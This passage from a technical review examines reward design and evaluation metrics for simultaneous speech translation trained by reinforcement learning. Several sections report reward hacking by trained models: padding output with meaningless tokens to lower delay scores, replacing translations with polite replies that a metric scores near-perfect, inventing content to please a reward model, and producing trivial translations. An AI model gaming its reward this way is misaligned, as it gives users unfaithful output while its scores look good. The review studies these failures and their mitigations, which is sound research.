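| Padded to two words a second | 20 | 1.8 | −2.2 | 1.8 |
| Ten arbitrary words after one second | 10 | −3.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 |

LAAL removes the advantage of stopping early and nearly all the advantage of padding. But it doesn't penalise truncation, because half a translation gets the same score as a complete one. When the missing words are scattered through the sentence, the score gets worse, because each remaining word counts as an earlier word arriving late. A good five-word condensation would score worse for the same reason. None of the three versions measures meaning, so arbitrary words produced at once get the best LAAL score in the table.

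Papi and colleagues give a real example from English-to-Spanish translation. A system began a sentence with "En primer lugar" where the reference had only "Primero", which shifted every later word against the imaginary translator's schedule. AL was 198 milliseconds and LAAL was 707, but the researchers found a true lag of 846 when they matched the words by hand. LAAL is still calculated as if the translation's words should be evenly spaced, although real speakers pause and change pace.

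They also found that an older system, which waits for a fixed amount of speech before it starts, produced shorter output when it waited less. It averaged 0.74 fewer words per sentence than the reference translations at its longest wait and 5.57 fewer at its shortest. The researchers did not check how much meaning was missing, but pressure for speed can evidently go together with short output even without reinforcement learning.

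### ByteDance's rewards for the whole translation

ByteDance's duration reward is a step-level reward, computed for each chunk. Its latency reward is one of the sequence-level rewards, computed over the whole output. *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0* defines it as

$$r^{L} = -\max\left(l,\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k\right)$$

The model produces some translation in $K$ chunks and waits $d_k$ chunks before the $k$-th of them. The longest acceptable wait is $l$, and the reward stops rising once the average wait falls to $l$.

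This formula doesn't depend on word counts, but a model can still exploit it. Suppose $d_k$ is the number of silent chunks since the previous piece of translation. A model that waits four chunks before each of three phrases has an average $d_k$ of 4. If it adds a filler word straight after each phrase, it produces six pieces of translation and the average falls to 2. A model that says one word immediately and then stays silent gets the highest possible reward, because the formula doesn't count silence after the last piece.

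The team says the model tends to produce "trivial translations" when this reward dominates, but gives no examples or measurements of this. Its ablation compares step-level rewards alone, sequence-level rewards alone, and two-stage training with both. VIP is the human rating of valid information, and AL is in seconds.

| Direction and rewards | BLEURT | COMET | VIP | AL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, step-level | 55.83 | 80.14 | 70% | 2.62 |
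| Chinese to English, sequence-level | 54.05 | 78.46 | 67% | 2.20 |
| Chinese to English, two stages | 55.60 | 80.09 | 71% | 2.30 |
| English to Chinese, step-level | 57.08 | 85.47 | 76% | 3.16 |
| English to Chinese, sequence-level | 58.35 | 85.70 | 72% | 2.69 |
| English to Chinese, two stages | 58.07 | 85.60 | 76% | 2.78 |

Sequence-level rewards led to about 15% less delay than step-level rewards in both directions, but VIP was three or four points lower. The team concludes that the model exploited the latency reward at the expense of quality. For English to Chinese, however, BLEURT rose by 1.27 points while VIP fell. A closer match to the reference translation can raise BLEURT even if listeners receive less information.

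This comparison is weaker evidence than the duration-only experiment. The sequence-level set also includes a quality reward for the whole translation, so the model wasn't training on latency alone. It also trained without the step-level rewards, and losing them could have lowered VIP by itself. A run with the sequence-level quality reward but no latency reward would separate the effect of the latency reward from that of losing the step-level rewards. VIP doesn't distinguish missing information from mistranslated information, and the team publishes no output lengths for this comparison.

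Chance is harder to rule out here too. The team doesn't report how many pieces of information the raters judged. With 500 independent judgements for each version, the standard error of the difference would be nearly three points. A real effect is more likely because the results agree in both directions, but its size is uncertain.

The two-stage version kept about three quarters of the reduction in delay for Chinese to English and four fifths for English to Chinese, with VIP as high as under step-level rewards or slightly higher. Output length probably doesn't explain its lower delay. On separate tests of single sentences, AL for the finished system's text was 0.32 seconds lower than for the fine-tuned model's for Chinese to English and 0.82 seconds lower for English to Chinese. LAAL was lower by 0.35 and 0.83 seconds, respectively.

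### Adjusting the KL penalty and training in two stages

ByteDance's team used two measures to keep the model from exploiting easy rewards. One is the adjustable KL penalty mentioned earlier. After each step $s$, a program updates the coefficient $\beta$:

$$\beta_{s+1} = \beta_s\,(1 + K_\beta\, e_s), \qquad e_s = \text{clip}\left(\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{D_{\text{target}}} - 1,\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right)$$

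The clip keeps each change small. With an illustrative $K_\beta$ of 0.1, $\beta$ would rise by 2% per step while the policy was far over the target, and would double in about 35 steps. The team reports no run without this adjustment, so its separate effect is unknown.

The other measure is to order the two training stages so that the first uses only step-level rewards. The team found these rewards generally easier to optimise and feared that a model trained on all the rewards at once would neglect the others. Step-level rewards also give the model a sensible starting point, because they reflect where human annotators chose to translate or wait.

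The ablation supports using both sets of rewards, but it doesn't test the order in which they were introduced. The team would have needed a fourth version trained on all the rewards from the beginning to test that.

### Meaningless words that lower the delay

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SeqPO-SiMT*, observed a model exploiting a reward for low delay during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to translate text that arrives a few words at a time. The model produced five translations of each source text. They scored each translation for quality with COMET and for delay with AL, normalised both scores within the group of five, and computed the reward as twice the quality score minus the delay score. They also truncated the delay score so that the model gained nothing by reducing its delay below a certain floor.

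When the researchers removed the floor, AL fell sharply below zero, while COMET kept falling. They found many meaningless tokens in the translations and suggest that the model had learned to lower its delay score just by producing them. With the floor in place, delay and quality both settled at reasonable values.

The padded output in the earlier table shows how this could work. Xu and colleagues' delay function takes the reference translation as an input, which suggests that they used the reference-length version of AL, which padding can push below zero. The team did not train with LAAL as the reward. Doing so might have removed much of the incentive to pad, but not the incentive to produce arbitrary words early.

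The team measured this shortcut, and a quality reward with double the weight did not prevent it. But it isn't length exploitation, because the model gained reward by adding tokens. The falling COMET scores show that the translations got worse, but the team doesn't say how much of the source meaning remained among the meaningless words.

It is unclear how the floor on delay was applied. The printed formula raises any normalised delay below the chunk size to the chunk size, which is three words in the paper's example. A delay normalised across five translations can't exceed 2, so every translation would get a delay score of 3 and the latency reward would have no effect. The code more likely applies the floor before normalising, when one chunk would be a natural minimum delay.

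The finished model did not seem to pad its output. On Chinese news, at the low-delay setting, the supervised model had an AL of 10.18 and a LAAL of 12.94, both measured in units of source text rather than seconds. A gap that wide indicates overlong output. Reinforcement learning lowered the scores to 9.29 and 9.92, which narrowed the gap from 2.76 to 0.63, and COMET rose from 84.34 to 85.17.

### Requiring a minimum quality before speed counts

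Ouyang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Policy Optimization for Simultaneous Translation of Unbounded Speech*, expected the same imbalance, because a model can translate earlier without translating correctly. Their method, HPO, makes the reward for low delay conditional on quality. It splits a long translation into sentences, matches them to those in the reference translation, and scores each match with MetricX, a trained metric that runs from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect). If a sentence scores below −5, the program records its delay as 10 seconds, however early it arrived.

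For example, a sentence with a MetricX score of −6 that arrives after one second counts as 10 seconds late, while one with a score of −4 that arrives after three seconds counts as three seconds late. A source sentence with no matching translation gets the worst score for both quality and delay, and so does a translated sentence that matches nothing in the reference. This rule directly penalises skipping a whole sentence, but a sentence that is missing only a clause may still score above −5 and keep its latency reward. The omission can still reduce the total reward, which also includes the quality score.

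The team compared this rule with simpler ways of combining quality and delay. All versions below the first row used reinforcement learning and normalised the two scores separately.

| Training | Delay (ms) | COMET | MetricX | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 1,216 | 0.735 | −4.52 | 0.626 | 44.5 |
| Scores added together | 1,555 | 0.798 | −3.41 | 0.642 | 41.1 |
| With a floor on the delay score | 1,805 | 0.806 | −3.39 | 0.651 | 42.2 |
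| Quality threshold for each long segment | 1,544 | 0.816 | −3.27 | 0.652 | 42.8 |
| Quality threshold for each sentence (HPO) | 1,383 | 0.823 | −3.21 | 0.662 | 43.4 |

The sentence-level threshold gave the best quality of the trained versions on all four metrics and the lowest delay. Applying a threshold to each sentence worked better than applying one to a whole segment, probably because a good sentence then can't make up for a bad one.

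However, the comparison doesn't show that the threshold prevented a latency shortcut. The researchers anticipated the shortcut, but it didn't appear in their control run, which simply added the scores together. A model exploiting the latency reward would have become faster but produced worse translations, whereas this one was slower than the supervised model and better on three of the four quality metrics. The threshold improved the balance between speed and quality for some other reason, perhaps by giving the model a clearer signal about which sentences were worth speeding up.

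With the threshold at −3, the delay rose substantially, probably because fewer sentences qualified for the latency reward. At −7 and −9, both delay and quality fell. The team averaged five training runs for each setting, which makes these results more reliable than most in this field.

Ouyang and colleagues found some omissions when they compared by hand 100 outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. In 28 of them the trained model waited for more context and phrased the translation better, in another 10 it was more faithful to the source, and in 6 it left something out. In the published example of an omission, a speaker explains that part of a program may contain errors "as they are grayed out". The trained model dropped that clause, which the earlier model had mistranslated as something about large nodes.

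The researchers attribute the omissions to MetricX, which they say favors fluency over completeness. The example fits that explanation, since a metric may well score a fluent sentence with a gap above a complete one with a strange ending. Pressure for low delay could also have contributed. The researchers don't report how often the earlier model omitted content, so the 6% doesn't show that omissions increased.

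The model failed more dramatically when the team used an older tool to match sentences, which finds a match for every reference sentence even if the translation is nonsense. The model learned to produce polite replies instead of translations. For an English sentence meaning that there is also an element of technique, its Chinese output meant "Yes, I understand. Thank you." MetricX scored this −0.53, which is almost perfect. All the content was missing, but the fault lay in how the program measured quality, and the team doesn't say whether the latency reward contributed. The tool that HPO uses can leave sentences unmatched, which lets the program penalise them.

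### Scoring the translation at intermediate moments

A separate delay score isn't strictly necessary. Labiausse, Fabre and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation Without Aligned Data*, trained a speech translator called Hibiki-Zero with a reward based entirely on BLEU. After every eight source words, a program compares the text produced so far with the reference translation of all the sentences the speaker has begun. The reward at moment $t$ combines this score with the score of the finished translation:

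$$r_t = (1-\alpha)\,\text{BLEU}(\hat{y}_t,\, y_t) + \alpha\,\text{BLEU}(\hat{y}_{\text{final}},\, y_{\text{final}})$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the model's text up to that moment, and $y_t$ is the matching part of the reference translation. The team set $\alpha$ to 0.4. A slow translation scores badly at the intermediate checks because it is missing words. Wrong guesses also lower the score, so the model gains little by producing arbitrary words early.

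This design treats delay as a temporary omission. A late phrase lowers the score only until it arrives, while an omitted phrase lowers it at every later check and for the finished translation. Other things being equal, training should therefore favor delaying a phrase over omitting it. This is an advantage over AL and LAAL, which give a half-finished translation a score as good as or better than a complete one's.

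The clearest comparison comes from adapting the model to Italian, where reinforcement learning reduced LAAL from 4.5 seconds to 3.5 and BLEU on the transcribed speech rose from 31.0 to 31.9. Labiausse and colleagues trained the model without a KL penalty but report no collapse. However, BLEU was also the reward, and they don't report a human check for missing content. The reward is computed only from the model's text, so it also wouldn't detect words that appear in the text but not in the speech.

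Lower values of $\alpha$, which put more weight on the intermediate checks, reduced the delay further with a limited loss of quality. In another run, the program compared each partial translation with the full reference translation, including sentences that the speaker hadn't begun. Quality improved but the delay increased. The team thinks the scores became too noisy to distinguish fast translations from slow ones.

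The starting model also limited how far the reward could reduce delay. When translations in the supervised examples always began after the end of a sentence, reinforcement learning reduced the delay only to about six seconds, much longer than in the main experiment. The model had never learned to start earlier, so it produced no early translations for training to reinforce.

### Training the timing while the words stay fixed

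*CRESiST* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rules out omission during training in a simpler way. It starts from a complete written translation of each source. At each step, a small network decides whether to take in another 400 milliseconds of speech or release the next token of that translation. If the speech ends first, the network releases all the remaining tokens, so every possible sequence of decisions produces the whole translation.

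A larger language model learns from these sequences. One part of its reward is for predicting each token correctly from the speech received so far, and another is for releasing more tokens sooner. The small network then learns to imitate the larger model's preferred timings. Since the words are fixed, neither network can improve its latency reward by deleting any.

The model can still translate before it has enough context. When the researchers gave the latency reward a large weight, both delay and quality fell. The guarantee covers only the training sequences. In use, the language model writes its own translation and can leave things out. Another language model produced the training translations, so the training data would include any omissions it made. The researchers do not count omissions in the output.

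On conference talks translated from English into Chinese, it scored 79.45 on a version of COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, with a delay of 1.49 seconds. A model with the same underlying language model but ordinary supervised training did worse, scoring 68.43 with a delay of 2.27 seconds. The comparison doesn't show how much the fixed wording contributed, because the whole training method differed.

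Le and colleagues then continued training with rewards modelled on HPO. On the conference talks, the score rose to 80.04 and the delay fell to 1.37 seconds. On a set of public lectures, the score rose from 73.73 to 78.47, but the delay rose from 1.14 to 1.23 seconds. This later training lets the model choose its own words, so it does not protect against omission as the earlier stage does.

### Leaving latency out of the reward

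*SimPOTrans* (Tan, Ouchi and Sakti, 2026) uses no latency reward. The model receives speech in chunks of a fixed length and may translate after each one. Users control the delay by changing the chunk length. The reward consists of the COMET score of the complete translation, a bonus for following the word order of the source and a penalty for repetition.

The researchers report that the most frequent error during training was repeating content from the previous chunk. They don't report how often the model left content out, so the study offers no direct evidence that omissions increased or disappeared.

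The reward for word order could encourage some omission. A program matches words in the source with words in the translation and calculates how similar their order is, ignoring words without a match. Suppose a sentence has five words and the translation moves the second one to the end. Its order score is 0.7, below the threshold of 0.9, so the translation receives a penalty of 0.04 at the weight the team used. If the translation drops that word, the remaining four are in the same order as in the source and the penalty disappears. The omission would lower the total reward only if it reduced COMET by more than 0.04.

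The trained model had better COMET and MetricX scores than the other systems tested, but much lower BLEU. Ouyang and colleagues saw a smaller discrepancy of this kind in HPO and considered it a possible sign of reward hacking. Tan and colleagues think their model rephrases sentences to follow the speaker's word order. In their example, BLEU falls from 54.2 to 30.8, although they say the translation conveys the core meaning. Rephrasing probably explains part of the difference, since the word order of the translations moved closer to the source in all three target languages. But the model may also omit details while keeping the core meaning. Counting omitted details before and after training would show whether training made it omit more.

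## How quality metrics and human raters register missing content

The training studies judged lost content mainly by automatic metrics, and several also used a metric as the quality reward. If a metric's score barely drops when a clause is missing, the omission hardly shows in the evaluation, and the policy loses little reward by leaving the clause out. The common metrics usually score a translation lower when words are missing, but the size of the penalty varies, and at least one of them can rank a truncated translation far above a good condensation.

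### How BLEURT works

BLEURT's score is a prediction of the rating a person would give a translation. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, built it on BERT, a language model that turns text into lists of numbers called vectors. One vector $v$ summarises the translation together with its reference, and a final layer converts it into a score:

$$\hat{y} = Wv + b$$

Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and BERT itself to reduce the squared difference between this score and the human rating.

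Human ratings were scarce, so the team first trained BLEURT on artificial examples. They made about 6.5 million altered versions of 1.8 million Wikipedia passages by replacing words, translating passages into another language and back, and dropping words at random. Dropping words was meant to prepare BLEURT for empty and truncated outputs.

For each pair, the model learned to predict several automatic signals, including word overlap and entailment, which holds when the altered version must be true if the original is. In the earlier example, "The committee has decided to postpone the vote to Friday because two members are unwell", a version that stops at "Friday" keeps only 10 of the 15 words, so its overlap falls, but the full sentence still entails it. In the last stage of training, on human ratings, the model has to learn how much people mind the missing reason.

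BLEURT's scores had an average correlation of 0.82 with human ratings on translations into English from a 2017 competition, compared with 0.48 for BLEU. BLEURT's correlation was 0.79 without the artificial examples.

The original BLEURT covered only English. *Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English* (2020) extended it to other languages, and Pu, Chung and colleagues (2021) found in *Learning Compact Metrics for MT* that multilingual metrics of this kind work best when built on a large model. ByteDance scored Chinese as well as English, so it must have used a multilingual version.

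### What a drop of several points means

A BLEURT point has no natural meaning, but a difference between two scores can be interpreted from how often people agree with a difference of that size. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) measured this agreement on 6,530 human-judged pairs of translation systems. The table gives the smallest score difference, on a scale of 0 to 100, at which human judges preferred the higher-scoring system in a given share of cases.

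| Metric | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-20 (multilingual) | 0.66 | 1.07 | 1.73 | 2.44 |
| Original BLEURT | 2.11 | 3.43 | 5.98 | never |
| COMET-22 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 1.53 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| BLEU | 1.39 | 2.34 | never | never |

ByteDance's duration-only model lost 8 and 12 BLEURT points, far beyond the range where people and the metric disagree about which system is better. The thresholds for that agreement don't show how much worse the translations were, or whether the cause was missing content or mistranslation. They also come from ordinary translation systems, few of which were likely trained to be brief.

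In *HOMURA*, adding a KL penalty raised COMETKiwi by up to 1.1 points while fewer core events survived. If the paper used a comparable version of COMETKiwi, then on the same scale people would agree with the metric about a difference of that size more than nine times in ten, so the conflict between the two measures is more serious than it looks. In ByteDance's comparison of latency rewards, BLEURT rose by 1.27 points while the human rating of valid information fell. People would normally agree with BLEURT about a rise that large more than four times in five.

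### One sentence, three short translations

Suppose the source is the German sentence "Der Ausschuss hat beschlossen, die Abstimmung auf Freitag zu verschieben, weil zwei Mitglieder krank sind", and the reference is the 15-word English translation quoted above. A condensed translation is "The committee put the vote off to Friday: two members are ill". A truncated one stops after "Friday", and a third is empty.

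**BLEU** calculates what share of the candidate's single words, and of its sequences of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares. Every word of a truncated translation may be correct, so these shares can't reveal what is missing. That job falls to the brevity penalty, which multiplies the result by

$$\text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c < r \end{cases}$$

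where $c$ is the length of the candidate and $r$ the length of the reference.

| | Condensed | Truncated |
|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 9 of 12 | 10 of 10 |
| Two-word sequences | 5 of 11 | 9 of 9 |
| Three-word sequences | 1 of 10 | 8 of 8 |
| Four-word sequences | 0 of 9 | 7 of 7 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| BLEU | 16 | 61 |

The calculation ignores punctuation and capitals, and it counts the absent four-word match as half a match, a common rule that keeps a single zero from making the whole score zero. The truncated translation scores almost four times as high as the condensed one, because losing a third of the sentence lowers the score much less than rewording it does. The empty translation scores 0.

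A designer who pairs BLEU with a time limit and uses ordinary full-length references would often reward truncation over condensation, though condensed references could reverse this. Deng and colleagues used BLEU as part of their reward, and Labiausse and colleagues used it as their entire reward. BLEU computed over a whole test set penalizes omissions even less, because it sums all the lengths before applying the brevity penalty, so extra words in one sentence can offset an omission in another.

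**BLEURT** and **COMET** should penalize the condensed translation less, because they give "ill" and "unwell" similar vectors. COMET also takes the source as input. Its 2022 version combines two models, one trained on overall human ratings and one that also learned to mark individual words as right or wrong. A missing word leaves nothing to mark in the translation, so the second model probably helps less with detecting omissions than mistranslations.

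**COMETKiwi** has the same design but uses no reference. This favours the condensed translation, which no longer has to match a fixed wording. The truncated translation has nothing that corresponds to the source clause about the two members.

In a back-translation check like *HOMURA*'s, translating the condensed version back into German recovers the committee, the vote, the day and the reason, while the truncated version yields all but the reason. If the check compares the result with the source using a single similarity score, the missing reason may lower the score only a little, since most of the sentence is intact. The back-translation model may also restore a missing word. Checking a list of facts one by one is stricter. An empty translation leaves nothing to translate back, so the designers have to set its score themselves.

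### Tests that delete words

*DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) tested whether 14 metrics scored English machine translations of 1,000 sentences in ten languages above deliberately damaged versions. Each damaged version contained one of 35 kinds of error, some of which delete a prepositional phrase, a noun, a verb, a subject or a name. Learned metrics such as BLEURT and COMET did much better than metrics based on matching strings. But a reference-free COMET model of the time was more sensitive to a misspelled or repeated word than to a completely unrelated translation.

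A second test from the same year, *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022), covers 68 kinds of error. A follow-up under the same title, *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2023), repeats it with newer metrics on 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs. Each example has a good translation and an incorrect one. A metric's score is the number of examples in which it rates the good translation higher, minus the number in which it rates it equal or lower, divided by the total. The table gives the scores for omission and the share of correct rankings they imply.

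| Metric | Score | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.427 | 71% |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.812 | 91% |
| COMET-22 | 0.822 | 91% |
| COMETKiwi | 0.918 | 96% |

BLEU detects missing content poorly, probably because dropping a word that the reference doesn't contain raises the share of matching words, which can outweigh the brevity penalty. COMETKiwi, which uses no reference, did best.

These results are encouraging for evaluation but are weaker evidence about rewards. A metric passes if it scores the complete translation higher by any margin, but a quality reward discourages omissions only if that margin exceeds what the policy gains from a shorter output. Many of the *DEMETR* deletions also leave the sentence ungrammatical by removing its subject or verb. A trained policy is more likely to produce a fluent sentence with a clause missing.

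Partial omissions seem to be harder for metrics to detect. *M^2PO* (2025), a study of training methods for translation, tested metrics on a benchmark in which people had marked hallucinated and omitted content. When the test included partial omissions, the performance of a large version of COMETKiwi fell by 11.60 points and that of XCOMET, a successor to COMET, fell by 10.78. The study describes this as a blind spot for fluent but incomplete translations. The comparison could be biased because the study proposes its own measure, based on a language model, but the finding is consistent with results from easier tests, which leave out partial omissions.

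Training data can help a metric detect missing content. Google trained MetricX-24 on many artificial examples of translations that omit or add content. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) credits these examples for the metric's comparatively good performance on a source language it had not been trained on. This complicates Ouyang and colleagues' explanation that their live translator omitted content because MetricX favours fluency over completeness. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) found that most translation metrics lean towards preserving meaning over fluency, and that MetricX is more evenly balanced than COMET. MetricX may therefore put less weight on meaning than COMET does without preferring fluency.

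*Omnilingual MT* (2026), a report on translation for 1,600 languages, found that metrics do not always pick out the same key words in a sentence as people do, and that they tend to favour literal translations. They can therefore penalize the loss of "not" or a number too lightly. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) replaced either the source or the reference with a wrong one and measured how much worse MetricX-24 scored the translation. The wrong reference worsened the score by about a third more than the wrong source did. If a reference already leaves something out, as subtitles often do, a metric of this kind may not penalize a translation for the same omission.

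### Scores for empty translations

Learned metrics do not give a score of zero to empty output, the most extreme form of omission. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, scored files of empty lines with COMET and COMETKiwi and compared them with the output of an online translation system and with fluent but unrelated sentences.

| Output | COMET, English to Chinese | COMET, Chinese to English | COMETKiwi, English to Chinese | COMETKiwi, Chinese to English |
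|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online system | 0.862 | 0.803 | 0.791 | 0.787 |
| Empty | 0.392 | 0.374 | 0.319 | 0.467 |
| Fluent, unrelated | 0.434 | 0.350 | 0.341 | 0.391 |

Metrics' leniency toward empty output rarely matters in evaluation. For most language pairs, an empty line scored higher than the system's real translation in well under 1% of cases, and the highest rate for any pair was 1.45%. No one would mistake a system that outputs nothing for a good one, though a few empty lines in a test set lower the average score less than they should.

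Suppose a designer trained a policy with COMETKiwi added to ByteDance's duration reward at equal weight. In the earlier example, a full translation that runs 20% too long earned 0.6 for duration. With the average COMETKiwi scores for Chinese to English, its total would be 0.6 + 0.787, or 1.39, while silence would earn 1 + 0.467, or 1.47. An equally accurate condensed translation that fits would earn the most, 1.79. But until the policy produces such translations, training would favour silence over a full translation that runs 20% too long.

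Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting the score of every empty output to zero, which would cut silence to 1 in this example. They also suggest running a string-based metric alongside to catch similar failures. The zero score doesn't apply to an output of one or two words, which might keep much of the undeserved score.

### Do metrics favour short translations?

If a metric scores short translations higher for being short, a quality reward based on it works partly as a second length reward. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (*Penalizing Length*, 2025) tested reference-free metrics for this bias. They had a language model rephrase passages of 200 to 500 tokens, and kept 1,759 pairs in which two professional annotators independently rated the shorter and longer versions equal in quality. A neutral metric would prefer the shorter version half the time.

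| Metric | Prefers shorter, from English | Prefers shorter, into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24, no reference | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| COMETKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| XCOMET | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash as judge | 40.6% | 42.2% |

Each column has roughly 850 to 900 pairs, so the standard error is a little under two percentage points. COMETKiwi's preference on translations into English and MetricX's on translations from English are therefore too large to attribute to chance. The other results for the three trained metrics are within or close to the range expected from chance. Gemini clearly favors longer versions.

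For Chinese-to-English translation, which *HOMURA* and Deng and colleagues both used in training, COMETKiwi scored the shorter version higher in 65% of 75 pairs. That share seemed to grow with the difference in length. The shorter version scored higher in all six pairs that differed by more than 60 tokens, but six pairs are too few to rely on.

Both versions in each pair were equally complete, so a metric that picks the shorter one is rewarding condensation, which designers of dubbing systems want. The bias would weaken a metric's protection against omissions only where it offset part of the penalty for them. Zhang and colleagues report how often each metric preferred the shorter version but not by how many points, which a designer would need to compare the bias with the penalty. No study covered here has trained a policy on these metrics and traced an omission to length bias.

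Zhang and colleagues' other experiment found a larger effect that is less relevant to training. They joined up to five consecutive passages of error-free translation and scored the text after adding each one. All six metrics gave the five-passage texts lower scores than the single passages, by 4 to 8 points out of 100 for MetricX and 1.5 to 5.6 for COMETKiwi. They traced the effect in MetricX to its training data, which contains few long translations without errors. Larger MetricX models did not reliably show less preference for shorter texts, but a version trained to predict errors per unit of length lowered its scores less as text was added.

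In GRPO, every output in a group translates the same source, so subtracting the group's average mostly cancels a penalty that depends on the source's length. A policy could still benefit from skipping whole sentences of a long source if the metric scored the shorter result as having fewer errors. The experiment lengthened source and translation together, so it doesn't test that case. Giving the metric a reference reduced the effect but did not remove it.

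### Adding content to please the reward model

A policy can also exploit a quality reward by generating too much content. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to translate subtitles from videos on the Chinese platform Bilibili. Its 72-billion-parameter reward model had learned to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from those of the untrained small model with 99.5% accuracy.

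During GRPO training, the reward kept rising, but the translations were worse than those from ordinary supervised training. The model had begun to add content that was not in the source, and the reward model scored these translations highly. In a separate assessment by GPT-4o, the translations first got closer to the strong examples, then fell behind again. The team attributes this to a change in the policy's outputs. The reward model had been trained only on the early model's mistakes, so it could not detect the new ones. Its near-perfect accuracy came from the uniformity of the data and did not reveal this weakness.

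The team saw nothing unusual in the length of the translations, so a monitor that tracked only length would have missed the problem. Under a time limit, invented words also use up time, and the policy might have to drop real content to fit them in. *RIVAL* had no time limit, so it does not test this. Neither *RIVAL* nor the best-performing version of *HOMURA* used a KL penalty, so omitting the penalty is safe only as long as the quality reward remains accurate.

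To fix this, the team retrained the reward model after each round on the policy's latest outputs. GPT-4o's rating of completeness rose from 3.40 out of 4 after the first round to 3.86 after the second, and accuracy rose from 2.69 to 3.28. In the third round, accuracy fell to 3.06 and completeness to 3.82, while COMETKiwi kept rising. The team then had the reward model predict BLEU as well, to tie it to the reference wording, and training on a different set of texts became more stable. Because BLEU scores condensed translations poorly, adding it would be a poor choice for a system with a tight time limit.

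### When leaving things out is acceptable

Human interpreters omit a lot. *Barriers to Effective Evaluation of Simultaneous Interpretation* (Wein et al., 2024) compared expert interpreting of Italian speeches in the European Parliament with machine translation of the transcripts. Two raters judged 590 sentences from each and found that 350 of the interpreters' sentences did not convey the full meaning, compared with 133 of the machine's. The interpreters averaged 3.17 out of 4, where 3 means that most of the meaning came across and only some detail may be missing.

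Interpreters omit some content as a strategy and some because they are overloaded. Interpreting scholars have long separated the two, as Makinae, Sakai and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Investigating Omission as a Latency Reduction Strategy in Simultaneous Speech Translation*. In 1971, Henri Barik distinguished "skipping" omissions, which lose very little, from "comprehension" omissions, which lose meaning. Later writers treat skipping as a legitimate way to manage time. Wein and colleagues found both kinds in their material and advise against using existing interpretations as reference translations because so many are incomplete.

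This kind of shortening changes metric scores. Wein and colleagues had a language model summarise the machine translations and scored the summaries with MetricX, here on a scale where higher is better. The unshortened translations averaged 0.735.

| Length relative to the reference | MetricX |
|---|---|
| Over 75% | 0.742 |
| 50 to 75% | 0.682 |
| 25 to 50% | 0.595 |
| 25% or less | 0.546 |

When the model paraphrased the translations instead, the MetricX score rose to 0.759, so rewording alone did not lower it. The researchers argue that metrics should not penalise a summary that loses no meaning, but they can't guarantee that their summaries lost none. A sentence cut to a quarter of its length has almost certainly lost some meaning, in which case a lower score is correct.

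Makinae and colleagues argue more directly for omission. They asked GPT-4o to delete the less important words from English sentences in TED talks, which removed 17 to 20% of the words, often words like "that", "really" and "actually". They then translated the shortened sentences and trained live translation models on the results by ordinary supervised learning. These models scored lower on BLEURT and COMET than models trained on full translations in the same word order, but more of their output was classed as faithful in an entailment test. For German, 2,370 sentences were classed as faithful, compared with 2,309 for the full-translation models, and the results for Japanese and Chinese were similar. The researchers conclude that standard metrics don't capture the benefit of omission.

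The entailment test can't support that conclusion if it runs from the fuller text to the shorter one, as their description suggests. They interpret the result as showing that the output is "semantically included" in the reference. But a full sentence entails almost any shortened version of itself, as with the committee's vote, so the test detects contradictions and additions but misses omissions. In one of their own examples, a speaker says he has come to understand the feelings of the comedian George Burns, who was still performing in Las Vegas well into his nineties. The model trained on omissions produced only "Ich habe verstanden" ("I have understood"), which the source also entails.

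Their measure of delay has a similar flaw. It adds up the waiting time of every word in the output, which makes long translations look slow, as intended. But an empty translation would get a perfect score of zero, so using the measure as a latency reward could teach a model to leave out content.

The researchers' reading of the outputs is less encouraging than their headline result. GPT-4o had mostly removed unimportant words from the training data, but the trained models often dropped key parts of the sentence, especially when they had to translate on a fixed schedule. With a more flexible schedule, the omissions were milder, such as leaving "exciting" out of "this exciting week". The study shows that words can be omitted acceptably, but that a model does not reliably learn to do this from examples.

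The evidence on dubbing is less direct. The professional dubs that Brannon and colleagues studied often missed the original timing but kept a steady speaking pace. A dubber who lets a line run slightly over has less need to cut it, so professionals may be protecting meaning as well as natural delivery. Testing this would require comparing how much meaning is preserved in tightly and loosely timed lines.

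### Telling condensation from damage

Raters can judge completeness if the instructions define it. On the four-point scale that Wein and colleagues used, an interpreter can omit inessential content and still get a 3. This suits live speech, but it gives a harmless omission the same grade as the loss of some nuance. *RIVAL* gives GPT-4o more specific instructions, under which a translation gets full marks for completeness only if it keeps all the main information and logical links, and every number, verb and object of a verb. The translator may compress other parts of the sentence and delete redundant modifiers. By this standard, the condensed version of the committee sentence would pass, and the truncated one would fail because it omits the reason.

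Under the same instructions, the judge is also told not to deduct accuracy points for logically plausible additions. Since the policy exploited the reward by adding content, the judge may have missed the more believable inventions. A rating scheme for this problem needs to count additions and omissions separately.

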